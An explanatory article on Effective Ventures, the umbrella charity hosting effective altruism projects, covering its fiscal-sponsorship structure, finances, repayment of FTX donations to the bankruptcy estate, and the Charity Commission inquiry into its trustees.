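# Effective Ventures: the charity umbrella of effective altruism, its FTX crisis and its break-up

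## How the umbrella worked: two charities, many projects

Effective Ventures (EV) is the joint name of two linked charities, Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) in England (EV UK) and its American affiliate, Effective Ventures Foundation USA, Inc. (EV US). Together they became the legal home of much of organised effective altruism. The movement's main conference organiser, its careers service, its giving pledge and one of its grant programmes were all part of EV. So were several groups working on risks from artificial intelligence, including the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). EV UK's single board was legally responsible for everything its projects did, so when one donor, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022, the bankruptcy became a problem for all of them at once.

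Effective altruism is a philosophy and social movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Its main causes are global poverty, animal welfare, and threats to humanity's long-term future, including those from AI.

### Origin and name

In 2011 effective altruists in Oxford had two main organisations. Giving What We Can asked people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, and 80,000 Hours advised people on choosing careers that do good. Both needed a legal form, so their founders set up one body to hold them, the Centre for Effective Altruism. They incorporated it as a company in February 2012 and registered it that November with the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales. The charity's entry on the Commission's public register, *Effective Ventures Foundation*, still lists only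 those two projects as examples of its work.

Over the following decade the umbrella took on conferences, support for local groups, an online forum and more. The team that ran these activities shared the umbrella's name, Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which was confusing because 80,000 Hours was part of the umbrella but a sibling of the team. The umbrella changed its legal name to Effective Ventures Foundation on 17 August 2022, according to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022*, and told the community in September. It added "(UK)" to the name in February 2023. CEA now refers only to the community-building project.

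### Following a grant

EV's arrangement with its projects is called fiscal sponsorship. The project is not a separate legal entity, so a host charity employs its staff, holds its money and is legally responsible for it.

GovAI, for example, left the University of Oxford in November 2021 and became a project of EV, based mainly in EV UK. If a foundation wanted to pay for two years of its research, GovAI could not sign the grant agreement, because it was not a legal entity. EV UK would sign it and receive the money in its own bank account. EV UK's finance staff would then record the grant in a restricted fund named after the project. A charity may spend the money in a restricted fund only on the purpose for which the donor gave it. In the year to June 2022, EV UK took in £2,835,876 for GovAI, spent £683,938 and carried £2,151,938 forward, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and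 Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023*. EV UK could not simply move that balance to another project, such as a careers podcast, even if the rest of the charity was short of money.

GovAI now hires researchers on employment contracts with EV UK, which runs the payroll, pays into their pensions and handles their visas. In 2022, EV UK's advisers included a firm of immigration solicitors.

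EV UK charged projects for its central operations according to use, and allocated central staff costs by the time staff spent on each activity. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* describes charges "based on analysed usage of central resources", which EV UK deducted from a project's fund as a reduction of its income. These accounts give no flat percentage, so the best available guide to the price of hosting is the total for support costs. For EV UK alone, that was £2.1m in the year to June 2022, about 6% of its spending on charitable activities, and £7.5m the year after, about 14%. The second figure includes £1.9m of professional fees in the year of the FTX crisis, so it probably overstates the cost of hosting in quieter years.

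GovAI's director ran the project day to day, including its research programme and recruitment. The trustees were the board members legally responsible for the charity, and at EV UK they were also its company directors. They kept the strategic decisions and reviewed the salary policy. They took advice from the chief executive and the project directors, and when one trustee opposed a resolution, the board usually postponed it for more discussion. EV UK did not adopt a formal Scheme of Delegation until early 2023, after FTX had failed. The scheme set out which powers passed from the board to the chief executive and the project leads.

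The umbrella appeals to young projects because they can start work without registering a charity, recruiting a board, commissioning an audit or setting up a payroll. They can also spend before their money arrives, when a new charity with an empty bank account would have to stop paying people. At 30 June 2022 the fund for the Forethought Foundation, a research project, was £2,077,067 in deficit because the agreement for its next grant came after the year-end.

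The same pooling also spreads losses. Because the projects are not separate entities, creditors and claimants have to pursue the whole charity, and regulators investigate the whole charity. For example, both charities spent money on the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for high-school students, but all its funding went to EV US. When FTX collapsed, EV US set the remaining money aside, and EV UK had to cover a shortfall of £1,403,659 from its own unrestricted funds, nearly as much as the £1,576,006 of free reserves it had left in June 2023. A restricted fund protects a donor's wishes, but it does little to protect the host charity if a project has already spent money that then fails to arrive.

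Some effective altruists worried that this structure gave one small board far too much power over the movement. Others worried that the board had too little power in practice, because it could give each of a dozen projects only slight attention, and a project director inside EV might face less scrutiny than the head of a small independent charity with its own trustees. Both worries could be right, since the board could close a project or replace its head and still not know much about what the project did day to day.

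### The projects

By 2022 the original two projects had grown to about a dozen. The table lists the main projects around the peak, with the two charities' combined restricted income for each in the year to June 2022. The sums are a rough guide to size, because they include part of the £11.1m in restricted money that EV US already held when the year began. Effective Ventures did not break that money down by project in the 2022 accounts.

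| Project | Work | Host | Restricted income, year to June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEA | Conferences, local groups, online forum, community health | Both | No separate fund |
| 80,000 Hours | Career research, podcast, job board, one-to-one advice | Both | £5.7m |
| Giving What We Can | Giving pledge and donation platform | Both | £1.3m |
| EA Funds | Grants to small or early-stage projects | Both | £51.2m |
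| Longview Philanthropy | Advice to large donors; research on catastrophic risks | Both, from January 2022 | £12.5m |
| GovAI | Research and training on AI governance | Both, mainly EV UK | £5.6m |
| Forethought Foundation | Research on global priorities; promotion of longtermist ideas | Mainly EV UK | £1.1m |
| Wytham Abbey | Conference venue near Oxford | EV UK | £17.0m |
| Non-trivial | Online programme for teenagers on global problems | EV UK | £0.8m |
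| Atlas Fellowship | Fellowship for high-school students | Both | £5.7m |
| Asterisk | Quarterly magazine | EV US | £0.6m |
| BlueDot Impact | Online courses for people seeking high-impact careers | EV UK, from the following year | None yet |

(Longtermism, in the Forethought row, is the view that improving the far future is a moral priority.)

The Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, both part of Oxford University, shared offices with EV UK at Trajan House in Oxford. EV UK held some money for them, but they were not its projects.

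EA Funds is by far the largest entry in the table, so a large part of the money in EV's accounts only passed through the charities. Together they spent £79.2m in the year, of which £50.3m went out as grants, including grants to 826 individuals. The Against Malaria Foundation received £3.8m, the most of any institution. The same legal entity thus contained an institute writing about the governance of advanced AI and a channel for donations to prevent malaria.

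### EV UK and EV US

Many of the projects were joint, with money and spending in both the UK and the US. That suited a movement with donors and staff in both countries, but a project's money could easily be in one charity and its costs in the other. Projects could address this by swapping funds. In the year to June 2023, CEA gave 80,000 Hours £2,025,000 of its money in EV UK, and 80,000 Hours gave CEA the same amount in EV US, with the donor's permission. Neither project gained or lost money overall, and 80,000 Hours could pay its British bills for longer.

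From 1 July 2021, EV UK was the sole member of EV US, then named Centre for Effective Altruism USA, Inc. A member of a non-profit company is somewhat like a shareholder, but without a claim on profits, and a sole member legally controls the company. EV UK therefore treated EV US as a subsidiary and published one set of accounts for both.

That control ended on 7 December 2022, the month after FTX's bankruptcy. The charities became independent of each other and agreed to coordinate some activities under an affiliation agreement. Effective Ventures did not explain the separation or name the members of EV US's board in its 2022 or 2023 accounts. Someone may have wanted to keep each charity's liabilities away from the other, but that is a guess based on the timing. EV UK dropped EV US from its figures as of 1 July 2022, five months before it gave up control, and the auditor, Crowe, qualified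 its opinion on that point alone.

### The board before the collapse

When FTX failed, EV UK had five trustees:

- William MacAskill, the philosopher whose book *What We Owe The Future* Forethought had just helped to promote
- Claire Zabel, a program director at Open Philanthropy, EV's largest funder
- Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had driven the Wytham Abbey project
- Nick Beckstead, who joined in July 2021
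- Tasha McCauley, who joined on the same day and also sat on the board of OpenAI

A sixth, the philosopher Toby Ord, had resigned that July. Two of the five also had roles at FTX's philanthropic arm.

The existing board elected new trustees, looking for people with expertise relevant to the charity's mission. Many charities choose trustees this way, and the trustees were unpaid. But neither the projects nor the wider community had a vote, and because the movement was so small, people with relevant expertise were likely to already hold posts with its funders or projects.

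Zabel's position is the clearest example. Effective Ventures acknowledged in its 2023 accounts that she had "significant influence over some of the funding decisions" that Open Philanthropy made about EV's projects, so she had a role at both the funder and the recipient of some very large grants. EV UK's 2022 accounts left Open Philanthropy out of the note on related-party transactions, although Zabel was a trustee throughout that year. The next year's note included it and gave the 2022 sum as £38.3m. When Zabel resigned in March 2024, another Open Philanthropy employee, Eli Rose, had already been on the board for seven weeks, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024*.

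### Income, and where it came from

Anyone who looks up EV UK's finances will see what looks like a spectacular crash. The charity-data site Open Charities, on its page *Effective Ventures Foundation*, shows income of £140,574,589 for the year to June 2022 and £61,955,574 for the next. It would be natural to blame FTX, and wrong. The first figure covers both charities and the second covers EV UK alone. The larger number breaks down as follows:

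| Component, year to June 2022 | Amount |
|---|---|
| EV UK's income | £55,694,454 |
| EV US's income | £57,270,659 |
| Funds EV US already held on 1 July 2021, booked as a donation | £27,820,848 |
| Less services that EV US gave EV UK | −£211,372 |
| Total | £140,574,589 |

The third line is the value of the net assets EV US already had, which accounting rules required EV UK to record as a gift when it took control of the American charity. Excluding that gift, the two charities together took in about £112.8m in the year. The page also lists 49 employees beside the £140.6m, but that staff count covers only EV UK. The two charities together had 92.

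EV UK's income, measured on a consistent basis, rose by 11% in the year FTX collapsed and fell later. The last column of the table below gives Open Philanthropy's share of EV UK's income from grants and donations, which excludes bank interest and other minor income.

| Year to June | EV UK's income | Grants from Open Philanthropy | Share of grants and donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £18.6m | – | – |
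| 2022 | £55.7m | £38.3m | 69% |
| 2023 | £62.0m | £39.0m | 64% |
| 2024 | £31.7m | £14.4m | 47% |
| 2025 | £12.1m | £7.1m | 63% |

Income tripled in the year to June 2022, though £17.0m of that year's money was for Wytham Abbey. EV UK's average staff grew from 29 in the year to June 2021 to 102 two years later, of whom 16 worked in central support. Income then halved in the year to June 2024, falling by £30.3m, of which £24.6m was a drop in Open Philanthropy's grants. This was probably partly because projects were starting to leave EV and raise money through their own legal entities.

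Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, supplied more than three-fifths of EV UK's grants and donations in three of the four years with available figures. In the last of them it gave £7,076,993 out of £11,242,238. Effective Ventures listed this dependence among its main risks in the 2025 accounts. To manage the risk, it worked closely with the funder's staff and expected "ample warning" before Open Philanthropy stopped paying for a project.

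## The FTX money and how it was paid back

FTX was once the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, where customers bought, sold and stored digital currencies. Its co-founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, told customers their money was safe while he spent billions of dollars of it on property, political donations and investments. On 11 November 2022 FTX and its affiliates, including his trading firm Alameda Research, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware. Customers had lost about $8bn, investors $1.7bn and lenders $1.3bn (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and he is serving a 25-year sentence.

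A federal appeals court upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction on 12 June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). In September he asked the US Supreme Court to review the conviction and an order to forfeit $11.02bn. The government's response was due on 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). The FTX estate (the bankrupt companies, run by court-supervised managers) is still paying creditors. FTX (2026) announced a fifth distribution, of about $900m, for 31 July. None of this is likely to affect EV, which settled with the estate in 2023.

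### What FTX gave EV

Bankman-Fried gave to effective altruist causes mainly through the FTX Foundation and its grant programme, the Future Fund. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* puts FTX's philanthropic giving from 2021 onward at about $190m. EV received $26,786,503 from FTX and its foundation in 2022, of which about $22.54m went to EV US.

The main record of what that money was for is a November 2023 court filing (number 3745 on the bankruptcy docket), in which the estate asked for approval of its settlement with EV US. *Habryka's Quick takes* pointed it out on the Effective Altruism Forum, and a commenter there summarised the earmarks. By that summary, most of the money was for CEA and Longview, with $2.5m for the Atlas Fellowship and about $750,000 each for Giving What We Can and the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the grant programmes within EA Funds. That leaves roughly $18.5m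 for CEA, Longview and any smaller recipients. It is less clear how CEA and Longview divided their share. *Golden Geese* lists a $15m FTX donation to Longview, but FTX may not have paid all of it, or may not have paid it all through EV US.

Effective Ventures has not published a similar breakdown for EV UK, but its 2023 accounts list FTX Foundation donations to EV UK of £1,478,708 in the year to June 2022 and £2,766,546 in the following year. Their sum, 4,245,254, is almost exactly the number of dollars that EV UK later repaid, so the figures are probably in dollars and mislabelled as pounds. If so, about two-thirds of EV UK's FTX money arrived after 1 July 2022, in the last few months before the bankruptcy.

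### Setting the money aside

EV UK reported the bankruptcy to its regulator on 19 November 2022, eight days after FTX filed. It then held £3.3m and $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024). The trustees put this money in a separate fund that the projects could not spend. Nobody had yet proved a claim to it, but if the projects had spent it and a claim had later succeeded, EV UK would have had to find the same sum elsewhere.

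The trustees also asked the National Crime Agency (NCA) for a Defence Against Money Laundering, a form of advance consent, and got one. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, someone who suspects that money comes from crime can commit an offence by using or transferring it, and returning it to the wrong person counts as a transfer. EV UK held money that might be stolen, so almost anything it did with that money carried some risk of prosecution.

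To get consent, the holder tells the NCA what it suspects and what it wants to do. If the NCA agrees, or does not refuse within seven working days, the holder has a defence to the main money-laundering offences for that transaction. Consent does not certify that the money is clean or protect the holder against a civil claim from the people who lost it. The Commission did not record which transaction EV UK's consent covered.

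### Why an innocent charity can owe money back

Clawback is the recovery by a bankrupt estate of money that the debtor paid out before its bankruptcy. The idea is that creditors should share whatever is left, and they can't do so fairly if the debtor has just given a large part of it away. The US Bankruptcy Code gives an estate several ways to recover such payments:

| Type of claim | What the estate must show | How far back it reaches | Does it fit a gift? |
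|---|---|---|---|
| Preference (section 547) | An insolvent debtor paid an existing debt, and that creditor got more than it would have in a liquidation | 90 days, or a year for insiders | Rarely, because a gift does not usually pay a debt |
| Actual fraudulent transfer (section 548) | The debtor intended to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors | Two years | Yes, if the estate can prove intent |
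| Constructive fraudulent transfer (section 548) | The debtor got less than reasonably equivalent value and was insolvent or close to it | Two years | Yes, and intent is irrelevant |
| Fraudulent transfer under state law (through section 544) | Much the same as the two claims above | Usually four years | Yes |

The FTX estate has used preference law against other crypto businesses, for example in its *Complaint for Turnover of Assets Pursuant to 11 U.S.C. § 542* (2024) against the exchange Huobi. Fraudulent-transfer claims matter more for a charity. Despite the name, a recipient can face one without having done anything wrong.

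An insolvent company that pays $1m in rent at the market price gets the use of an office in return, so its creditors are no worse off than after any other fair purchase. If it gives the $1m to a charity instead, there is $1m less for its creditors. That is enough for the gift to count as a constructive fraudulent transfer, even if the donor meant well and the charity knew nothing.

A recipient has a defence if it both took the money in good faith and gave the debtor value in exchange. A law firm's investigation later found no evidence that anyone at EV knew of the fraud, which helps show good faith. Value would be hard to show, because the Code defines it as property or the settling of a debt, and EV's conferences and career advice were for other people. The Code also protects many ordinary donations to charities from constructive claims, but Congress limited that protection to gifts from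 natural persons, so it would not cover gifts from FTX's companies.

Someone who received a grant of FTX money from EV US might have been safer than EV US itself. Under section 550, a later recipient can keep the money if it gave value in good faith without knowing that the original transfer was open to challenge, and that value need not have gone to the debtor. A researcher who did paid work for EV US could argue that the work counted as value. According to the commenter in Habryka's thread, the estate acknowledged in its filing that such recipients might have additional defences and that suing many of the smaller ones would cost more than it was worth.

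### Two settlements

On 14 November 2023 the estate asked the Delaware bankruptcy judge to approve a settlement in which EV US would pay more than $22.5m, according to Cameron (2023), in *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*. EV UK reached its own settlement the same month, after taking independent legal advice. The payments were:

| Charity | Amount paid to the estate |
|---|---|
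| EV UK | $4,246,503 |
| EV US | $22,540,000 |
| Total | $26,786,503 |

The EV US figure here is the total minus EV UK's payment, and it matches the $22.54m in the court filing.

The Charity Commission's report on the affair gives only the smaller payment, which a reader could easily mistake for everything EV repaid. Habryka noticed that it was far below the figure EV had announced and asked whether the two conflicted. They don't, because the Commission regulates only EV UK.

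EV UK ring-fenced £3,580,291 but recorded the settlement in its accounts at £3,340,021, which left £240,270 in the fund. The difference looks like a currency gain, because the settlement was in dollars and EV UK held most of the money in pounds, which had risen against the dollar. The ring-fenced sum matches the settlement at about $1.19 to the pound, close to the exchange rate in mid-November 2022. The recorded sum matches it at about $1.27, close to the rate on 30 June 2023.

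### What "100%" covers

Effective Ventures said when it announced the settlements that the $26.8m equalled "100%" of what the two charities had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022. The percentage leaves out about $2.7m that EV US had also received in 2018 and 2019, nearly all of it in 2018. The estate gave up its claim to that earlier money as part of the deal, so EV US repaid about 89% of everything the estate had traced to it.

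The commenter in Habryka's thread thought the 2018 money would have been much easier to defend. Most of it had arrived more than four years before the bankruptcy, outside the period state law usually covers. It would also have been harder to show that Alameda was already insolvent in 2018.

Effective Ventures also said that all the money it paid had either come from FTX or been allocated to the settlement "with the knowledge and support of their original donor". This is easy to check for EV UK, whose ring-fenced fund was larger than its payment, but harder for EV US. Effective Ventures' 2022 accounts show that EV US had £44.4m in net funds at 30 June 2022, of which only £16.2m was unrestricted. Its settlement came to around £18m. Unless EV US still had most of FTX's money, or its finances had improved a lot since then, it would have needed a donor's agreement to pay in full. Habryka guessed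 that Open Philanthropy was covering the cost. EV replied that it had already secured the funding and that new donations would not go towards the settlement, but it did not name a donor.

### What the projects lost

Even so, EV UK spent some of its other money repairing the damage. The largest sum was the £1.4m Atlas shortfall, which EV UK had to cover once EV US ring-fenced the programme's funding. According to a reply in Habryka's thread, Atlas was not left short, so EV UK, as its host, bore the loss.

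The same thing happened on a smaller scale at Project Solve, which aimed to get young people working on global problems. FTX was its only funder. The project closed after the collapse, and EV UK covered a deficit of £137,524. A third project, a property called Lakeside that provided accommodation in Oxford, never received the money it was expected to get from the FTX Foundation. At the end of June 2023, it had a deficit of £133,627, which EV UK planned to clear by selling the property.

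Atlas and Project Solve together cost EV UK £1,541,183 in unrestricted money. None of this went to the FTX estate, so it does not contradict EV's statement about how it funded the settlements. But donors who had given EV UK money for general use bore part of the cost of FTX's collapse.

EV UK's free reserves fell from £11.8m to £1.6m during the same year, but that fall overstates the cost. About two-thirds of it was an accounting change, in which EV UK stopped counting £6.8m belonging to CEA and EA Funds as free reserves because donors now gave that money specifically for those projects. The two deficits account for about 15% of the fall.

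Lawyers and other advisers may have cost more than the deficits did. EV UK spent £1.9m on central professional fees in the year to June 2023, up from £167,715 the year before. Effective Ventures did not break the fees down by purpose, and a fast-growing charity would have needed more advice anyway, but FTX and the regulator's inquiry seem likely to explain much of the increase.

The effect on the surviving projects' plans is harder to measure. Some raised money from other donors and some cut their planned spending. By March 2024, Effective Ventures reported that all the affected projects in EV UK had either adjusted their plans or found other funding. It had also tightened its financial controls so that a project that lost its funding would have enough money left to close in an orderly way.

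### Should EV have paid in full?

The legal case for repaying the money was strong, at least for EV US. All of the 2022 money fell within the two-year period, and EV US had given FTX nothing in return. The commenter in Habryka's thread thought EV US had most likely concluded it had "zero viable defenses" for 2022 and used the settlement to get the older claims dropped.

EV had also received too much money for the estate to ignore. FTX's companies had made more than 1,200 charitable donations, and the estate's lawyers pursued the largest first, according to the court-appointed examiner, quoted in Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report*. By the time of that report, the estate had collected about $70m from more than 50 non-profits without going to court. If that figure includes both EV payments, EV supplied well over a third of it.

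A court fight would have been expensive even if EV had won part of it. Two of EV UK's trustees had held roles at FTX's philanthropic arm, so the estate's lawyers would have had many questions and a right to demand documents. Until the case ended, donors would have wondered whether their gifts would go to FTX's creditors. The rival exchange Binance is contesting a much larger claim, for $1.76bn, and a judge has trimmed parts of it but let the rest proceed, according to Law360's *FTX's $1.8B Clawback Suit Against Binance, Zhao Can Proceed*. EV UK, by contrast, got a general release from any further claim by the estate.

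The moral argument for returning the money doesn't depend on the details of bankruptcy law. Bankman-Fried had been spending his customers' money, and a movement devoted to doing good would have looked very bad if it had kept its share. When BERI, another effective altruist non-profit, announced its settlement with the estate, a commenter called the decision right both ethically and strategically.

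However, charity trustees cannot return money just because it feels right. Donors gave it for charitable purposes, so the trustees need a good reason to spend it on anything else, such as a debt the charity actually owes. If EV had had a decent defence, its trustees would have had a duty to consider using that defence, or at least to bargain for a discount.

One possible defence was that EV had given FTX value in return for the grants, because EV's projects did the research and community-building that FTX's foundation wanted. This is a reasonable description of how grants work, but it fits badly with the Code's definition of value and does little for a customer whose deposit paid for the grant.

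EV UK had a better argument because it was in England. In *Rubin v Eurofinance* (2012), the UK Supreme Court refused to enforce an American bankruptcy court's clawback judgment against defendants who had not submitted to that court. The estate might have had to start again under English law, which could have given EV UK leverage in negotiations. But EV UK's share was only $4.2m, and the money was unspent in a ring-fenced fund while the Charity Commission investigated how the trustees were handling it. EV UK had also reported the money as possibly criminal, and holding out for a discount would have meant paying lawyers to keep it.

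## What the regulator and the lawyers found about the trustees

In 2022 two trustees of EV UK, which received grants from FTX, also had roles in FTX's philanthropy. Nick Beckstead was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and William MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to its grant programme, the Future Fund. The Charity Commission did not name them in its report, but EV had already done so in January 2023.

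A trustee must act only in the charity's interests, while a foundation's chief executive must look after the foundation. These duties are usually compatible, because the charity and the foundation want the same projects to succeed. They can conflict over how closely the charity should check the source of a donor's money, or how much it should rely on that donor. Someone who works for the donor is badly placed to argue for closer checks or less reliance, even if he gains nothing personally.

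TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023) reports that the Future Fund gave about $33m to organisations connected to MacAskill, including $13.9m to CEA and $17.9m to Longview. Those two grants alone exceed the $26.8m that both EV charities received from FTX that year, so TIME's figures probably include money that FTX promised but never paid.

### The inquiry

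EV UK's trustees told the Commission about both FTX roles in the serious incident report they filed on 19 November 2022. Charities file these reports when something has caused or threatens significant harm to people, money or the charity's reputation. The Commission asked for more detail, and on 2 December the trustees replied that they had excluded the conflicted trustees, whom they called "non-participating", from all discussions and decisions about the bankruptcy. That left Claire Zabel, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Tasha McCauley to handle the crisis.

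On 19 December the Commission opened a statutory inquiry. It announced the inquiry on 30 January 2023 and said it had no indication of wrongdoing by the trustees at that time. It examined whether the charity's assets were at risk and whether the trustees were protecting them. It also examined how the trustees ran the charity, including their relationships with funders and handling of conflicts of interest.

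The trustees filed a second serious incident report on 12 February 2023, this time about a safeguarding matter. The Commission gave the charity formal advice on 3 January 2024 and published its report on 22 May, 17 months after opening the inquiry.

The Charities Act 2011 gives the Commission a range of powers, and it used only the milder ones:

| Power | What it allows | Used in this case? |
|---|---|---|
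| Section 46 | Open an inquiry into a charity, with or without a suspicion of wrongdoing | Yes |
| Section 47(2)(a) and (b) | Require written answers and copies of documents from anyone who holds relevant information | Yes, several times |
| Section 15(2) | Give advice on how to run the charity | Yes |
| Section 75A | Issue an official warning | No |
| Section 76 | Suspend trustees, restrict transactions or appoint an interim manager | No |
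| Section 79 | Remove trustees | No |
| Section 84 | Order the charity to take specific steps | No |
| Section 181A | Disqualify someone from being a trustee | No |

The information powers matter most for judging the findings, because the Commission used them on third parties as well as on the trustees and so did not have to rely only on what EV UK chose to hand over. The Commission can give advice under section 15(2) to a charity that has done nothing wrong, and such advice is not an order.

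This outcome was mild compared with those of other published inquiries. In early 2023 an effective altruist skimmed ten older inquiry reports and found that about eight had ended with the charity closing or with action over its trustees. The count was quick, though, and many inquiries, unlike this one, begin with obvious misconduct.

### Good crisis management, weak governance

The Commission found that in the weeks after FTX failed, the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly", met their legal duties to protect the charity's money and taken independent legal advice. They also cooperated fully with the inquiry. Amy Spiller, the Commission's head of investigations, said EV UK was now "on a surer footing for the future", according to Civil Society's *Regulator ends investigation into charity backed by failed crypto platform* (2024).

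The regulator was less impressed by how the charity had worked before the crisis. Because of the two trustees' FTX roles, it was not always clear whether they were acting for EV UK or for the foundation. EV UK's governing document explained how to manage conflicts of interest, but nobody had trained trustees or staff to recognise conflicts or told them how to raise them. Until October 2022, the month before the collapse, new trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts when they joined.

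Asking trustees to declare conflicts of interest when they joined would probably not have been enough. Beckstead became a trustee in July 2021, and TIME dates the FTX charitable arm he led to 2022. MacAskill had co-founded the charity years before FTX existed. To catch conflicts that arise after trustees join, a charity has to ask about them regularly.

Even so, the Commission found no evidence of "any unmanaged conflicts of interest" over the FTX Foundation's money, and none that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. This deserves some weight, since the Commission could demand documents from outsiders. But a charity that doesn't ask its trustees to declare conflicts has fewer records that would reveal a badly handled one. The finding covers only the handling of FTX's grants, and the Commission did not say whether EV UK should have been more wary of FTX as a donor.

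The Commission also said nothing specific about Open Philanthropy, EV UK's largest funder and Zabel's employer, although the inquiry's scope included relationships between trustees and funders. All its published findings about conflicts of interest concern FTX.

The financial criticisms were that EV UK did not follow its financial policies or review them regularly as its income grew. It had no dedicated finance team until 2022, although it had spent £14.1m in the year to June 2021, according to Effective Ventures' 2022 accounts. EV has since acknowledged that some projects spent money in 2022 that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid.

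EV UK also filed its accounts for the year to June 2022 late. The Commission received them on 6 October 2023, 159 days after the deadline, according to its *Accounts and annual returns*. The auditor signed them only on 24 August. The finance team was new, and FTX's bankruptcy, the inquiry and a first set of accounts covering both charities would have slowed down any team. EV UK filed on time in each of the next two years.

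The second incident report was about a safeguarding incident involving a former trustee, which happened before that person joined the board. The Commission found that the trustees had investigated proactively and had found no similar wider problem at the charity. The trustees revised their safeguarding policies, and the Commission used its power to give advice to suggest making them more robust. The person involved resigned.

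EV UK welcomed the report as a finding of "no wrongdoing". The Commission did not use those words, but they fairly summarise its conclusions about conflicts and assets. In the same statement, Effective Ventures (2024) quoted the Commission's view that the trustees had "sought to put these things right at the earliest opportunity". It left out the start of the sentence, where the Commission identified "these things" as weaknesses in the charity and its governance.

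### The Mintz investigation

The Commission published no findings about what the trustees had known about Bankman-Fried. Shortly after the collapse, EV had hired an American law firm, Mintz, to look into that. EV wanted to prepare for possible legal action, show the Commission that it was being proactive, and find out whether anyone in an influential position had done something wrong.

Jason Halperin, who led the investigation, had spent 11 years as a federal prosecutor in the office that prosecuted Bankman-Fried. His team reviewed tens of thousands of documents, interviewed dozens of people and finished in September 2023. It found no evidence that anyone at EV knew about the alleged fraud at FTX and Alameda. EV announced this result that December, and Halperin (2023) confirmed it in a statement the next day.

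The best support for this came from Bankman-Fried's trial. Three of his former colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, had pleaded guilty and were cooperating with prosecutors. They testified that only they and Bankman-Fried had known about the fraud. Cooperating witnesses have good reason to tell prosecutors about anyone else involved, so Mintz was very likely right on this point.

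It is harder to know what else Mintz learned, because EV has not published the report and has no plans to publish further details. EV said that some information came from people who had not agreed to its release, and that publication could waive legal privilege, which lets a client keep its lawyers' advice and some related work confidential. Both are normal reasons for a charity that might face lawsuits. But outsiders can't see which questions Mintz asked, and EV was both the client and the subject of the investigation.

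The published conclusion is also narrow. Someone could have known nothing about stolen deposits and still have had good reasons not to trust Bankman-Fried. When EV announced the result, it acknowledged that knowledge of criminal activity was not the only concern.

### The warnings about Bankman-Fried

Within about a week of the bankruptcy, Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* reported that people in the movement had doubts about Bankman-Fried years earlier. In March 2023, TIME published a much more detailed account, based on documents from the period and interviews with seven people.

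Bankman-Fried founded Alameda in 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and effective altruists supplied most of its early staff and money. By April 2018 its managers wanted him to leave. Four of them confronted him, offered to buy him out and threatened to resign if he stayed. In a planning document for the meeting, they accused him of "misreporting numbers" and of failing to tell investors about poor results. He refused, so the four left, along with about half of Alameda's 30 employees.

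Mac Aulay and others told leaders of the movement that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, rejected standard business controls and had taken full ownership of Alameda after promising to share it. At least three people warned MacAskill in 2018 and 2019, according to TIME. Its sources said Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, later co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had also heard warnings. Bankman-Fried was on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism at the time, and left it in 2019.

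TIME's sources said leaders had played down the warnings as ordinary start-up quarrels or one person's word against another's. Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, recalled that MacAskill "basically took Sam's side" in a call with Mac Aulay. Bouscal, a close friend of Mac Aulay, was with her during the call but did not take part. Another person told TIME that some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of internal politics from her time running the Centre, which may help explain why they discounted her warnings.

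None of the people who gave these warnings said they had reported a specific crime or foreseen anything on the scale of FTX's collapse. Prosecutors date the start of the fraud to 2019, after much of this had happened. Ben West, who left Alameda before FTX existed, argued in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* that people who had left by then could not have had first-hand knowledge of the improper relationship between the two companies.

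That is a good answer to the charge that EV's leaders should have known about the fraud, but a weaker one to the charge that they should have kept their distance from Bankman-Fried. A claim that a man misleads his investors is relevant to anyone deciding whether to run his foundation, and to a charity deciding whether to rely on his money. In 2022, MacAskill offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter. When Musk asked MacAskill whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, he replied, "Very much so!"

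Neither the Commission nor Mintz has said publicly whether Beckstead or MacAskill told the other trustees about the warnings when FTX's money arrived. If neither man told them, the rest of the board was judging a major donor without information that two of its members had.

### Why the people involved said so little

MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions, citing the investigation EV had commissioned. Karnofsky did not respond to a list of questions. MacAskill gave a longer account more than a year later, in *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024).

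MacAskill had drafted a public post soon after the collapse, but his own lawyers strongly opposed publishing it. He had another draft ready by March 2023, but Mintz objected that his account might influence what other witnesses told its investigators. He recalled the firm saying that the draft came close to making it consider resigning. EV generally wanted to follow Mintz's view but couldn't share its legal advice with him, so he found it hard to judge for himself.

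MacAskill also said his exchange with Musk was only meant to put Musk in touch with Bankman-Fried, who saw Twitter as an investment that could make more money to give away. He said he had been talking to Musk because Musk had pledged to give away at least half of a very large fortune.

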